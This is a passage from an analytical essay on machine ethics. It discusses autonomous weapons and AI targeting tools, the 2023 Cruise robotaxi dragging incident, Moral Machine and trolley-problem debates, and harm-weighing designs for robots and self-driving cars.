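Arkin took his evidence about soldiers from a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. He wrote that only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Seventeen per cent thought that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, and those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

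These figures are disturbing, but they are not a benchmark for killing, because they mostly record attitudes and the mistreatment they cover includes unnecessarily kicking someone or damaging property. They are also of little use for understanding deaths that have nothing to do with anger. The crew over Kunduz wanted to attack the Taliban but had the wrong building. A calm robot would still have had the wrong location, although Arkin's fourth reason fits the case well, because the crew kept interpreting what they saw as the compound they expected.

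Arkin also cited interviews with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War, of whom only 15% had fired at the enemy although 80% had the chance. Historians have since disputed these figures. Arkin used them to show how hard it is to make people fight, but soldiers who are reluctant to kill also spare people, including some they have wrongly identified as enemies. A robot without fear or anger would presumably lack this reluctance too.

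Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, replied to this line of argument in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012). He argued that a robot might be able to detect a human with its sensors, but could not reliably determine whether that person was a civilian. He thought better sensors would not be enough, because the laws of war contain no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions essentially defines civilians as everyone who is not a combatant, so soldiers have to identify them using common sense and an understanding of what other people intend.

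Arkin accepted part of this, and his own list of unsolved problems includes software that can distinguish combatants from noncombatants better than people can. He expected engineers to solve it, while Sharkey saw no good reason to assume that they would. Image recognition has improved greatly since 2012, which weakens the part of Sharkey's argument about sensors, but a better camera still can't show whether a man carrying a rifle through a village is joining an attack or guarding his sheep.

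### When 95% accuracy isn't enough

Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians. An army uses it to scan a town of 1,000 people, 50 of whom are fighters. It flags 95% of the 50 fighters, which is about 48 people. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 950 civilians, which is again about 48 people, so half of the people it flags are civilians.

The general formula is:

$$P(\text{fighter} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

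Here *p* is the share of fighters in the population, *s* is the share of fighters that the classifier flags, and *c* is the share of civilians that it correctly leaves alone. The same classifier gives very different results in different places:

| Fighters among 1,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 5% |
| 50 | about 48 | about 48 | 50% |
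| 5 | about 5 | about 50 | 91% |

The classifier's list of suspected fighters is fairly accurate on a front line where half the people are soldiers, but in a town with only a handful of fighters, almost everyone on the list is a civilian. A commander can therefore learn little from a manufacturer's accuracy figure without also knowing who lives in the area. To bring civilians down to 5% of the list in the town with 50 fighters, the classifier would have to clear about 99.7% of civilians while still finding 95% of the fighters.

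Engineers can make the classifier stricter, which means it flags fewer civilians but misses more fighters. A robot can let a doubtful target go because it doesn't need to protect itself, which is Arkin's first reason. But the fighters it misses may kill the soldiers next to it, and someone has to decide how much of that risk to accept to spare civilians.

A person can also check each name, but this only helps if the checker has time and some information that the classifier didn't use.

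### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation into software called Lavender in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him the army had used Lavender in the first weeks of the war in Gaza to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

According to Abraham, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. People set the score needed to put someone on the list, and lowering it added suspects. The officers said they knew from checking a sample that about 10% of those marked were errors. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it had little or no connection to an armed group. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mostly to check that the target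 was a man.

On this account, Lavender was a decision-support system whose users approved its suggestions so quickly that their approval added little. It did not control a weapon. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It said that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

The officers also said that the army itself, not a classifier, decided how many civilian deaths to accept. In the first weeks, they said, it allowed attacks expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant whom Lavender had marked. For some senior commanders, it allowed more than a hundred. The military said that it assessed proportionality separately for each strike. But if the officers were right, a perfectly accurate list would still have led to the deaths of many civilians, because the army often bombed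 suspects at home with their families. Arkin's governor also has limits of this kind, in the table that links a target's importance to the harm permitted.

### The school in Minab

The American campaign in Iran relied on another decision-support system, the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence for military planners. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior US officials said that it had helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for attacking them.

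Two Tomahawk cruise missiles, which fly to a location people have given them, hit the school. The Trump administration at first tried to blame Iran, but in March The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, says that walls and separate entrances had divided the school from the compound by about 2017. Satellite images from the following year showed a football field and brightly painted structures. An American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but the note went into a system separate from the main targeting database, which still listed the site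 as a military facility.

Much of what is publicly known about AI's part in the strike comes from unnamed officials who described the Pentagon's inquiry to Bloomberg. They said over-reliance on AI was one of several causes. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that Maven helped cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

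The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that public reports do not establish that AI chose the school. It also reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. It is also unclear from the public reports whether the planners would have caught the error without Maven. The database entry was wrong before any software processed it, and people working only from that entry might have made the same mistake more slowly.

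Psychologists call it an "omission error" when an automated system gives no warning and its user therefore does nothing. The officials' account closely fits this description. The Australian cadets did roughly the opposite when they stopped trusting the labels after one mistake. They had one person to look at and could see the scene for themselves. The American planners had to prepare for an operation that hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, and they may have had no obvious reason to doubt a site's military listing.

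The Pentagon had removed another safeguard by cutting the teams that map where civilians are and suggest ways to attack that endanger them less. According to Zee News, no member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. People, not software, decided on the cuts and ordered such a fast campaign.

Palantir later added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with it said it had already found some anomalies. A decision-support system that works may prevent attacks like this one, since comparing a target with old notes and recent images is tedious work that computers do quickly. But nobody outside the military and Palantir can check how often the feature finds or misses a school.

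A UN-backed mission has since found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reported. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which the mission reports to.

One of the few public measures of Maven's accuracy comes from before the war. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reported that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. The system may have improved since then. The figures also measure object recognition, which is easier than deciding whether an object is a lawful target and would not by itself have protected the children in the building in Minab.

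### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has brought armed drones closer to autonomy. Many are small aircraft that a pilot flies into a target using an onboard camera. Radio jamming often cuts the connection during the final approach. Terminal guidance solves this problem by having software track a target the pilot has selected on the screen and steer the drone for the last stretch without further instructions.

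Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. These figures measure how often drones hit the targets their pilots chose, so they don't show whether the pilots chose well. Better aim could still protect bystanders, because a drone that loses its signal may crash away from its target.

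A drone with terminal guidance is not an autonomous weapon under the definition used here, because a person selects the target. But once the connection is lost, that person can no longer call off the attack. At 90 km/h, a drone takes 20 seconds to fly 500 metres, which is long enough for a family to walk out of a house beside the target. The drone will continue its attack unless engineers have added something like MinAI.

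Ukrainian developers have also built software that finds targets by itself. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report that Avengers, a Ukrainian defence ministry platform, identifies 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week from drone footage, but they don't say how many of those identifications are wrong. Some people who make such systems are cautious about letting them choose what to attack. Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. A system that misses hidden tanks doesn't necessarily mistake civilians for soldiers, but loosening its settings to find more tanks would probably cause more false alarms.

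Most of the harm that small drones have done to civilians in Ukraine seems to have involved human pilots. The UN human rights office counted nearly 400 civilians killed by short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians in the Kherson region were crimes against humanity. Pilots there had followed people who were walking or travelling in cars and ambulances, and had dropped explosives on them while watching on a screen. These pilots attacked even though they could recognise civilians better than any current classifier can. Terminal guidance that tracks whatever target the pilot selects would have made their attacks more accurate.

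## What happens when rules conflict or do not fit the situation?

The drone pilots in Kherson broke a rule that fitted their situation, since they could see that they were attacking civilians. Rules can also give poor guidance to people who follow them, either because two rules conflict or because nobody foresaw the situation when writing the rule.

We can tell moral judgement from compliance only when the rules give bad guidance or none. On an ordinary street, a car that follows a rule about pedestrians and a driver who cares about them will both brake for a child. When a rule no longer serves its purpose, a person with judgement may notice and do something else, whereas a machine that merely complies will carry on. These cases are an imperfect test, because a machine can also fail for technical reasons, such as a blocked sensor or a wrong map. Both kinds of failure played a part in an incident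 in San Francisco in October 2023.

### San Francisco, 2023

On the night of 2 October, a driverless Cruise taxi was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. The light turned green and both cars set off. A woman then began to cross the road on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her in front of the taxi. The Nissan's driver fled. The taxi hit her at about 19 mph, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it set off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

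Cruise (2024) released an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024) combined the two into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and advised readers to assume that both show Cruise in the best possible light.

The taxi had tracked the woman for more than half a minute. It correctly predicted that she would be out of its lane before it reached her, so it sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in front of it. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the taxi's predictions for the Nissan and the woman were already consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether either would get in the taxi's way, not what would happen if they hit each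 other.

Exponent calculated that the taxi would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. It reacted about half a second too late. A human driver would probably have hit her too, because people usually need more than a second to react even to a hazard they expect.

What the taxi did next was much worse than what a careful person would have done. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision the car either stayed where it was or pulled over out of traffic, depending on what it had hit, where on the car the impact was and how serious it seemed. The software got several of these facts wrong:

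| Question | What had happened | What the software concluded |
|---|---|---|
| What did the car hit? | A woman | Something that might be a person |
| Where was the impact? | At the front | At the side |
| Where was she after the car stopped? | Under the car | It was no longer tracking her |
| Was the car already in the outermost lane? | Yes | No, because of an error in its map |
| Why were the wheels turning at different speeds? | Her body was holding the car back | The car had a malfunction |

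According to Exponent, the car dragged the woman because its software misjudged where the impact had occurred. The software located an impact by checking where the object had been just before it. The woman lay so close to the bumper that the lidar could detect only one raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore registered a side impact, treated it as less serious than a frontal one, and chose to pull over. Even after registering a side impact, it would have had no reason to move if the map had been right.

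A side camera had her legs in view the whole time. The car stopped only when it registered the difference in wheel speeds as a fault in the car. Otherwise, it might have dragged her as far as 100 feet.

Cruise's engineers had given the car the right rule for this situation, which was to make an emergency stop and stay there. The car applied a different rule because it misjudged where the impact was. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. The driver wouldn't have needed to know which side of the car was hit, because they would have just seen a woman fly off the car in the next lane and been too worried to move.

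Engineers can program some of that caution into a car. Koopman thinks the car should have waited briefly for Cruise's remote staff, who connected within five seconds, by which time the car was already moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also suggests this. Koopman suspects that Cruise preferred to keep its cars moving because people had criticised it for blocking traffic with stranded ones. If so, a rule against causing a nuisance took priority over caution, much as Waymo's courtesy towards buses did.

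Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and changed it so that a car in the same situation would stay still. It estimated that the flaw could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about five million miles, so ordinary driving would probably not have revealed the flaw. At that rate, the same flaw would have caused about 3 to 27 such collisions over the 271 million miles Waymo has driven.

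The people at Cruise also followed a rule too literally. Before the company met its regulators on 3 October, more than 100 employees knew that its car had dragged a woman along the road. Cruise planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", so its staff didn't mention the dragging aloud, and bad internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that they meant to mislead anyone, but called the approach fundamentally flawed. Playing a video might count as disclosure in a narrow sense, but anyone who had considered what the regulators needed to know would have mentioned the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the meeting.

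### When the car will hurt someone whatever it does

The Cruise taxi could have spared the woman further harm by staying still. Philosophers and journalists have paid more attention to cases where every option hurts somebody. Most of these are versions of the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In her example, the driver of a runaway tram can steer it away from five people and onto a track where it will kill one.

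In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) asked the public what cars should do in such cases. Visitors to their website saw two possible outcomes of a crash and were asked to click on the one they preferred. In one example, a car's brakes have failed. If it carries straight on, it kills three elderly people crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy inside.

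Each session contained 13 dilemmas from a pool of about 26 million. The site varied how many lives were at risk, whether they were humans or pets, and the humans' age, sex, fitness and social status. It also varied whether those at risk were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to save them. By the time of the paper, visitors from 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million choices.

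The strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones, which means they spared the young in about three choices out of four. They had weaker preferences for saving women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. Given a single character to save, they were less inclined to save a criminal than a dog.

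Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three groups with similar preferences. The Western group contains North America and much of Europe. In the Eastern group, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, the preference for sparing the young was much weaker. In the Southern group, mostly Latin America and countries with French influence, the preferences for sparing the young and women were stronger, and the preference for sparing humans over pets was weaker. People in more unequal countries distinguished more sharply between executives and the homeless, and people in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

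The visitors were volunteers, not a representative sample, and the researchers warned policymakers not to treat the results as the final word. The format may also have produced some of the preferences. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) added the option of having the car treat both lives equally, and most people chose it.

Even a perfect survey would only show what people want. If engineers trained a car to match the Moral Machine data, it would steer towards a homeless man to save an executive. That choice would reflect public opinion, but hardly any moral theory would justify it.

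The German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) had already rejected that kind of choice. Its members, who included philosophers, lawyers and car industry managers, published 20 rules. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property, as the website's visitors did. Under Rule 9, a car in an unavoidable accident must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, commission member Christoph Lütge was asked whether a car should hit a child or an older person. He answered that human dignity ruled out any such choice.

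Rule 9 also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, yet it allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. One way to reconcile this tension is to distinguish between a policy that lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows who will be in danger and a decision to kill a particular person to save others. The ban on distinctions applies only once an accident is unavoidable, so it doesn't stop a car from slowing down more for children because they run into the road.

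In Rule 8, the commission held that a choice between one life and another depends on the actual situation, including the unpredictable behaviour of the people in it, so nobody can program it in a way that is "ethically unquestionable". It gave the example of a driver who kills one person to save several. Under German law the driver acts unlawfully, but a court that looks at the circumstances afterwards may find that he was not culpable. A programmer has to decide beforehand and for every car, so code that allowed the killing would make a general rule of something a court can excuse only case by case.

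A car facing a dilemma will still do something, and rule 8 of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving doesn't settle what that should be. The commission mainly wanted engineers to prevent dilemmas through defensive driving, better brakes and limits on where the cars may go. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving made the ban on weighing lives by personal features binding.

### Do trolley cases mislead?

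Some philosophers think the trolley problem is a poor guide to how self-driving cars should respond in a crash. In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids (2016) described three differences. The tram driver in the thought experiment decides alone and in an instant, while engineers, companies and regulators decide together, long in advance, how a whole fleet will respond. The thought experiment also leaves out legal and moral responsibility, which car designers can't ignore. Finally, the tram driver knows exactly who will die, while a car can only estimate probabilities. Being willing to steer the tram towards one person to save five doesn't settle whether a car should take a 10% chance of killing one pedestrian or a 3% chance of killing four.

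Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, argued that the assumptions behind these cases conflict, because the car must have too little control to avoid a crash but enough to choose its victim. He thought that ordinary situations, such as approaching a crosswalk with limited visibility, raise more important questions. The same software handles these situations repeatedly, so a slightly less cautious setting can lead to many injuries without the car ever having to choose a victim. He also thought that where people reasonably disagree, the answer should come from politics rather than from a philosopher's judgment about a case.

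In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2020) accepted that real crashes seldom resemble trolley problems, but argued that the problems are still relevant. They are meant to isolate one factor and test whether it matters morally, not to predict real crashes. A physics student similarly begins with a frictionless slope. Once we know whether the number or ages of the people at risk matter when the outcome is certain, we can start to work out how they matter when it is not.

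Keeling is right that designers face these questions whether or not they discuss trolley cases. Dividing risk between a cyclist and a passenger means deciding how much each one's safety counts, even if no crash ever follows. But his defence works better for philosophers' careful use of the cases than for a website that collects millions of clicks, especially if the answers depend on which options the site offers. Himmelreich's complaint about attention also seems fair. No trolley case would have helped Cruise, because its car had an option that would have spared the woman further harm and caused nothing worse than a traffic jam.

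### Open-ended terms in war

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but people could argue about whether it covers a bicycle or a toy car. Lon Fuller replied that even the plain cases depend on the rule's purpose, and asked whether the ban would stop local patriots from putting a working army truck on a pedestal as a memorial. Several central terms in the laws of war are at least as open to interpretation as "vehicle".

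Proportionality depends on whether civilian harm is "excessive" in relation to the military advantage, but the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions contains no scale for comparing the two. Arkin's governor avoids making the comparison itself by using a table of permitted harm that people fill in beforehand, but the right answer can change during a mission. A bridge is a valuable target while an enemy column is approaching it and much less valuable after the column has crossed. People also disagree on the comparison. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal in The Hague thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would value civilian injuries and military advantage in the same way.

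Civilians lose their protection while they take a "direct part in hostilities". The ICRC's 2009 guidance says an act counts only if it is likely to cause a certain kind of harm, would cause it directly, and is meant to support one side against the other. Under this guidance, a civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front is taking a direct part, but one who drives it from a factory to a port is not. The two trucks look the same from above. A teenager who picks up his phone when a patrol passes may be reporting it to insurgents or calling his mother.

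Surrender has no fixed form. The law protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, stops fighting and doesn't try to escape, but the enemy has to recognise this. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, waved white cloths at a small unmanned aircraft that an American battleship was using to find targets. Soldiers had presumably never surrendered to a drone before, but the sailors watching the video understood because they knew what people mean by waving a white cloth.

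Engineers could add white cloths to a list of surrender signals, and a good image classifier would probably recognise them. But the next group of soldiers might surrender in a way that isn't on the list, such as by taking off their boots and sitting down in the road.

### Can moral judgement be written down as rules?

Some philosophers have built a general argument on cases like these. John McDowell, in *Virtue and Reason* (1979), drew on Aristotle to argue that nobody could set down what a good person knows as a code. However carefully someone wrote it, situations would arise in which applying it mechanically would be obviously wrong. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, discussed this as an objection to autonomous weapons. It goes roughly as follows:

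1. Acting well across the whole range of situations takes moral judgement, and no set of rules can capture that judgement.
2. A machine can only follow rules that people have written for it.
3. So no machine can act well across the whole range of situations.

The Cruise case is a good test of the first premise because the missing rule seems easy to write: after hitting a person, don't move until someone has checked. But staying put could be more dangerous if the car has stopped on a level crossing with a train coming, or if its battery is on fire. The engineers could add "unless staying would be more dangerous", but to apply that exception, the car would have to compare the danger of dragging the person with the danger of leaving her there, which is the judgement the rule was supposed to replace. They could list the dangers instead, but then someone would have to know that the list was complete.

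A utilitarian would reject the premise, because utilitarianism has a single rule, to do whatever has the best consequences overall. This objection has merit but gives engineers little help, because it is still difficult for the machine to predict the consequences and decide how good or bad each one is.

One reply to the whole argument is that people fail in hard cases too. The Nissan's driver, who had the judgement that machines supposedly lack, hit a woman without braking and drove away. People also apply rules mechanically. According to American military logs that WikiLeaks published in 2010, the crew of an attack helicopter in Iraq reported in 2007 that two men were trying to surrender. A military lawyer advised that nobody can surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed the men. Sixteen years earlier, the sailors off Faylaka had concluded that people could surrender to an aircraft.

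This reply is strong if the question is whether to allow the machines. Under the German commission's second rule, licensing depends on whether the cars cause less harm than human drivers, so a car could qualify while failing badly in a few strange situations. The argument from codes does not show that such situations are common, or that people handle them better on average.

This reply is weaker if the question is whether the machine has moral judgement. A person who fails in a hard case may have been careless, frightened or badly advised, and could have done better with the same abilities. The Cruise car performed as well as its design allowed. Every car in the fleet also had the same flaw and would have made the same mistake in the same position. A bad rule is therefore more dangerous in a machine than in one driver's head, but engineers can correct it everywhere at once.

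The other reply is to challenge the second premise, which was more plausible when McDowell was writing than it is now. Much of a modern self-driving car's behaviour is learned in training rather than written down as rules. Aristotle thought people become good through upbringing and practice, not by memorising a code, so McDowell's argument gives no reason to think a machine couldn't also learn from examples. If moral judgement can't be reduced to rules, a system that doesn't need them may even be the right kind to have it.

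Cruise's car shows that learning isn't enough by itself. Its learned model of how people and vehicles would move correctly predicted that the woman would leave the car's lane. But people had decided how the rest of the system would use those predictions, and they hadn't accounted for a collision between two other road users. Learned models also tend to be least reliable in situations unlike their training data, and written rules often don't cover those situations either.

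More general models may do better. A language model that can discuss an unfamiliar situation might well advise against moving a car when a pedestrian has just disappeared in front of it. Waymo's vision-language model is too slow for steering, but a stopped car can wait for an answer. If such a model gave good advice in enough strange cases, it would weaken the argument considerably.

It would be hard to know how a trained system handles exceptions to a rule. Engineers can read a written rule and look for exceptions, but they can find out what a trained system has learned mostly by testing it, and they can test only the situations that somebody thinks of. According to Koopman, Cruise's staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" after the San Francisco collision, when they discussed how impractical it was to track a pedestrian through a collision like that one.

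## Can a machine weigh harms itself, and would that be moral reasoning?

A machine could predict how badly each of its options would hurt people and choose the least harmful one, instead of following a separate rule for each situation. This might help it cope with situations that nobody foresaw. Researchers have built a few machines that do this, but mostly for laboratories and simulators. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England in Bristol, built some of the first. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (2025), he said that there were still no ethical robots in the real world.

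Weighing harms involves predicting them and deciding what counts as harm, how much is too much, and how to compare one person's harm with another's. These machines differ in how much of this they do themselves.

### Robots that predict a fall

Until 2014, Winfield thought it was impossible to build a moral machine. He changed his mind when he considered a passer-by who sees someone about to walk into a hole in the pavement. To help, the passer-by needs kindness but also has to predict that the person will fall and that stepping in will prevent it. A robot could make such predictions with a simulator, which engineers already used to test robot software.

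Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a small wheeled robot a simulation of itself and its surroundings. Every half-second, this "consequence engine" simulated about 30 possible next actions, each for 10 seconds into the future, and predicted what would happen to the robot and to anyone nearby. The researchers illustrated the idea with a robot that detects a woman walking towards a hole. The software rates the danger of each option from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

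| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to woman | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 | She falls into the hole |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Turn right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into her |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | She falls into the hole |

If the woman is equally safe whatever the robot does, the software picks an action that is safe for the robot. Otherwise, it picks the action that leaves her in the least danger. Here, the robot turns right and bumps into her. A robot with a hard constraint against touching people would have let her fall.

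In the experiments, a second robot stood in for the human. It could steer around obstacles but couldn't detect the hole, a 60-centimetre square that existed only in the software. The first robot drove into the stand-in's path, which made the stand-in swerve away from the hole. This worked in every run. The team then added another stand-in, equally far from the hole, and ran the experiment 33 times. The robot saved one stand-in in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14.

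In those 14 runs, the robot had enough time to save one of them. In a blog post, Winfield (2014) explained that the robot sometimes "dithers". It starts towards one stand-in, detects that the other is also in danger, and changes direction. The software chooses again every half-second without taking its last choice into account, and neither stand-in has priority. In the more successful runs, small accidental differences in timing and position broke the tie.

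The researchers could have added a rule for choosing between the two, but they thought ethicists should decide that, not engineers. That is reasonable if the question is whom to save. But hardly anyone thinks it is better to save neither, and an instruction to stick with the first choice would probably have prevented most of the failures without ranking one above the other.

People had fixed almost everything of moral interest in advance. They chose the danger ratings and the rule, told the robot where the hole was, and assumed that each stand-in would keep going straight. The robot itself predicted what would happen. If someone changed "least" to "most" in the rule, the same predictions would help the robot steer people into holes.

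In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield called the robot an "ethical zombie" because it had to follow its harm-minimising rules and could not justify its decisions afterwards. But he also classed it as an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense, because it evaluates the consequences of its actions and uses a rule to choose between them. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper told him that the robot could attend to one kind of moral consideration, which is a much weaker claim than saying it can work out what is right all things considered. Winfield told Elektor, an electronics magazine, that being programmed to behave ethically doesn't make a machine unethical, but that his robots, unlike people, can't choose whether to behave ethically.

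### A planner that shares out risk

Unlike Winfield's robot, a car can rarely predict with near certainty that someone will be hurt, so it has to compare small chances of different injuries to several people. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that does this all the time, not only when a crash is unavoidable.

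The planner generates many possible paths and calculates a risk for each road user on each path:

$$R = p \times H$$

Here *p* is the probability of a collision. A neural network predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain that prediction is, and the planner works out *p* from this. *H* is the harm the collision would do to the person, from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible):

$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1 \Delta v - c_{\text{area}}}}$$

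*Δv* is the change in speed the collision would cause, which depends on the speeds and masses of both parties and the angle between them. The constants come from American crash records and depend on which part of the vehicle is hit and whether the person is protected by a vehicle. *H* leaves out age, sex and damage to property.

Gerdes and Thornton had avoided calculating harm because doing so could penalise a motorcyclist for wearing a helmet. Ignoring personal features removes only part of this problem. A collision changes the heavier party's velocity less (a smaller *Δv*), so a planner that minimised harm could still put the owner of a large, safe car at more risk than the owner of a small one.

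Five principles determine which path the planner chooses:

- **Lowest total risk.** The planner favours paths with a low average risk across all road users. Geisslinger and colleagues call this the Bayes principle.
- **Equality.** It favours paths on which people's risks are similar.
- **Priority for the worst-off.** It favours paths on which the worst harm that could happen to anyone is as small as possible, even if that harm is unlikely.
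- **Responsibility.** It gives somewhat less weight to the risks of people who caused the danger.
- **Maximum acceptable risk.** It rejects any path above a fixed limit unless no other path is available.

The first four principles make up a weighted cost:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

*J_B* is the average risk, *J_E* is the average gap between any two people's risks, *J_M* is based on the worst possible harm, and *J_R* is the discount for responsibility. People choose the weights *w*. In normal driving, the planner also counts discomfort and slow progress against a path. If no path meets its requirements, it scores paths only on risk.

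Suppose this planner is overtaking a cyclist on a narrow road while another car approaches. The car can pass close to the cyclist or move out towards the other car. A collision with the cyclist would do her harm of 0.5, and a collision between the cars would do harm of 0.25 to the one person in each. The probabilities are invented, and much higher than in real traffic:

| | Pass close | Move out |
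|---|---|---|
| Chance of hitting the cyclist | 2% | 1% |
| Chance of hitting the other car | 0.4% | 2% |
| Cyclist's risk | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Passenger's risk | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Other driver's risk | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Total risk | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Average risk (*J_B*) | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Average gap (*J_E*) | 0.6% | 0% |

Passing close has the lower total risk, while moving out shares the risk equally. The worst possible harm is 0.5 on both paths, so priority for the worst-off doesn't favour either. If people give the total and equality the same weight, and nobody is responsible for the danger, passing close scores 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 and moving out scores 0.5 + 0 = 0.5. The planner picks the lower score, so it moves out. It would pass close only if people gave the total more than six times the weight of equality.

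Passing close gives the cyclist ten times the risk of anyone else so that the passenger can arrive sooner, while moving out multiplies the other driver's risk by five with no benefit to him. Equality alone would be a poor guide, because it would rank a path on which everyone had a 2% risk above passing close. A sensible driver would wait behind the cyclist, and the maximum acceptable risk can make the planner do the same. If people set it at 0.3%, the planner would reject both paths as long as it could stay behind her.

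Arkin's governor has no equality principle, so it would put all the risk on the people in one taxi if that reduced the total damage.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios against a "selfish" planner that minimised only its own car's risk and a standard one that did not consider risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner gave pedestrians, cyclists and other road users much lower risks than the selfish one did. The risk to the car itself was similar under both, and the increase under the ethical planner was smaller than the reduction for pedestrians and cyclists. In the simulated crashes, however, the two planners did similar harm to other road users as a group. The researchers attributed this discrepancy between risk and actual harm to imperfect risk estimates and the small number of crashes.

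Geisslinger and colleagues gave all the principles equal weight only as an example, and said that society should choose the real weights. They didn't test the responsibility principle because the simulated road users didn't react to the car. This principle, which might be the most controversial, is meant to discourage people from stepping in front of cars they know will stop, but it could also give less weight to a child who runs into the road. The harm formula deliberately ignores age, which would make it harder to excuse her because she is young. The researchers always keep the reduction below 100%, so the planner gives her some weight. They also concede that it can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life.

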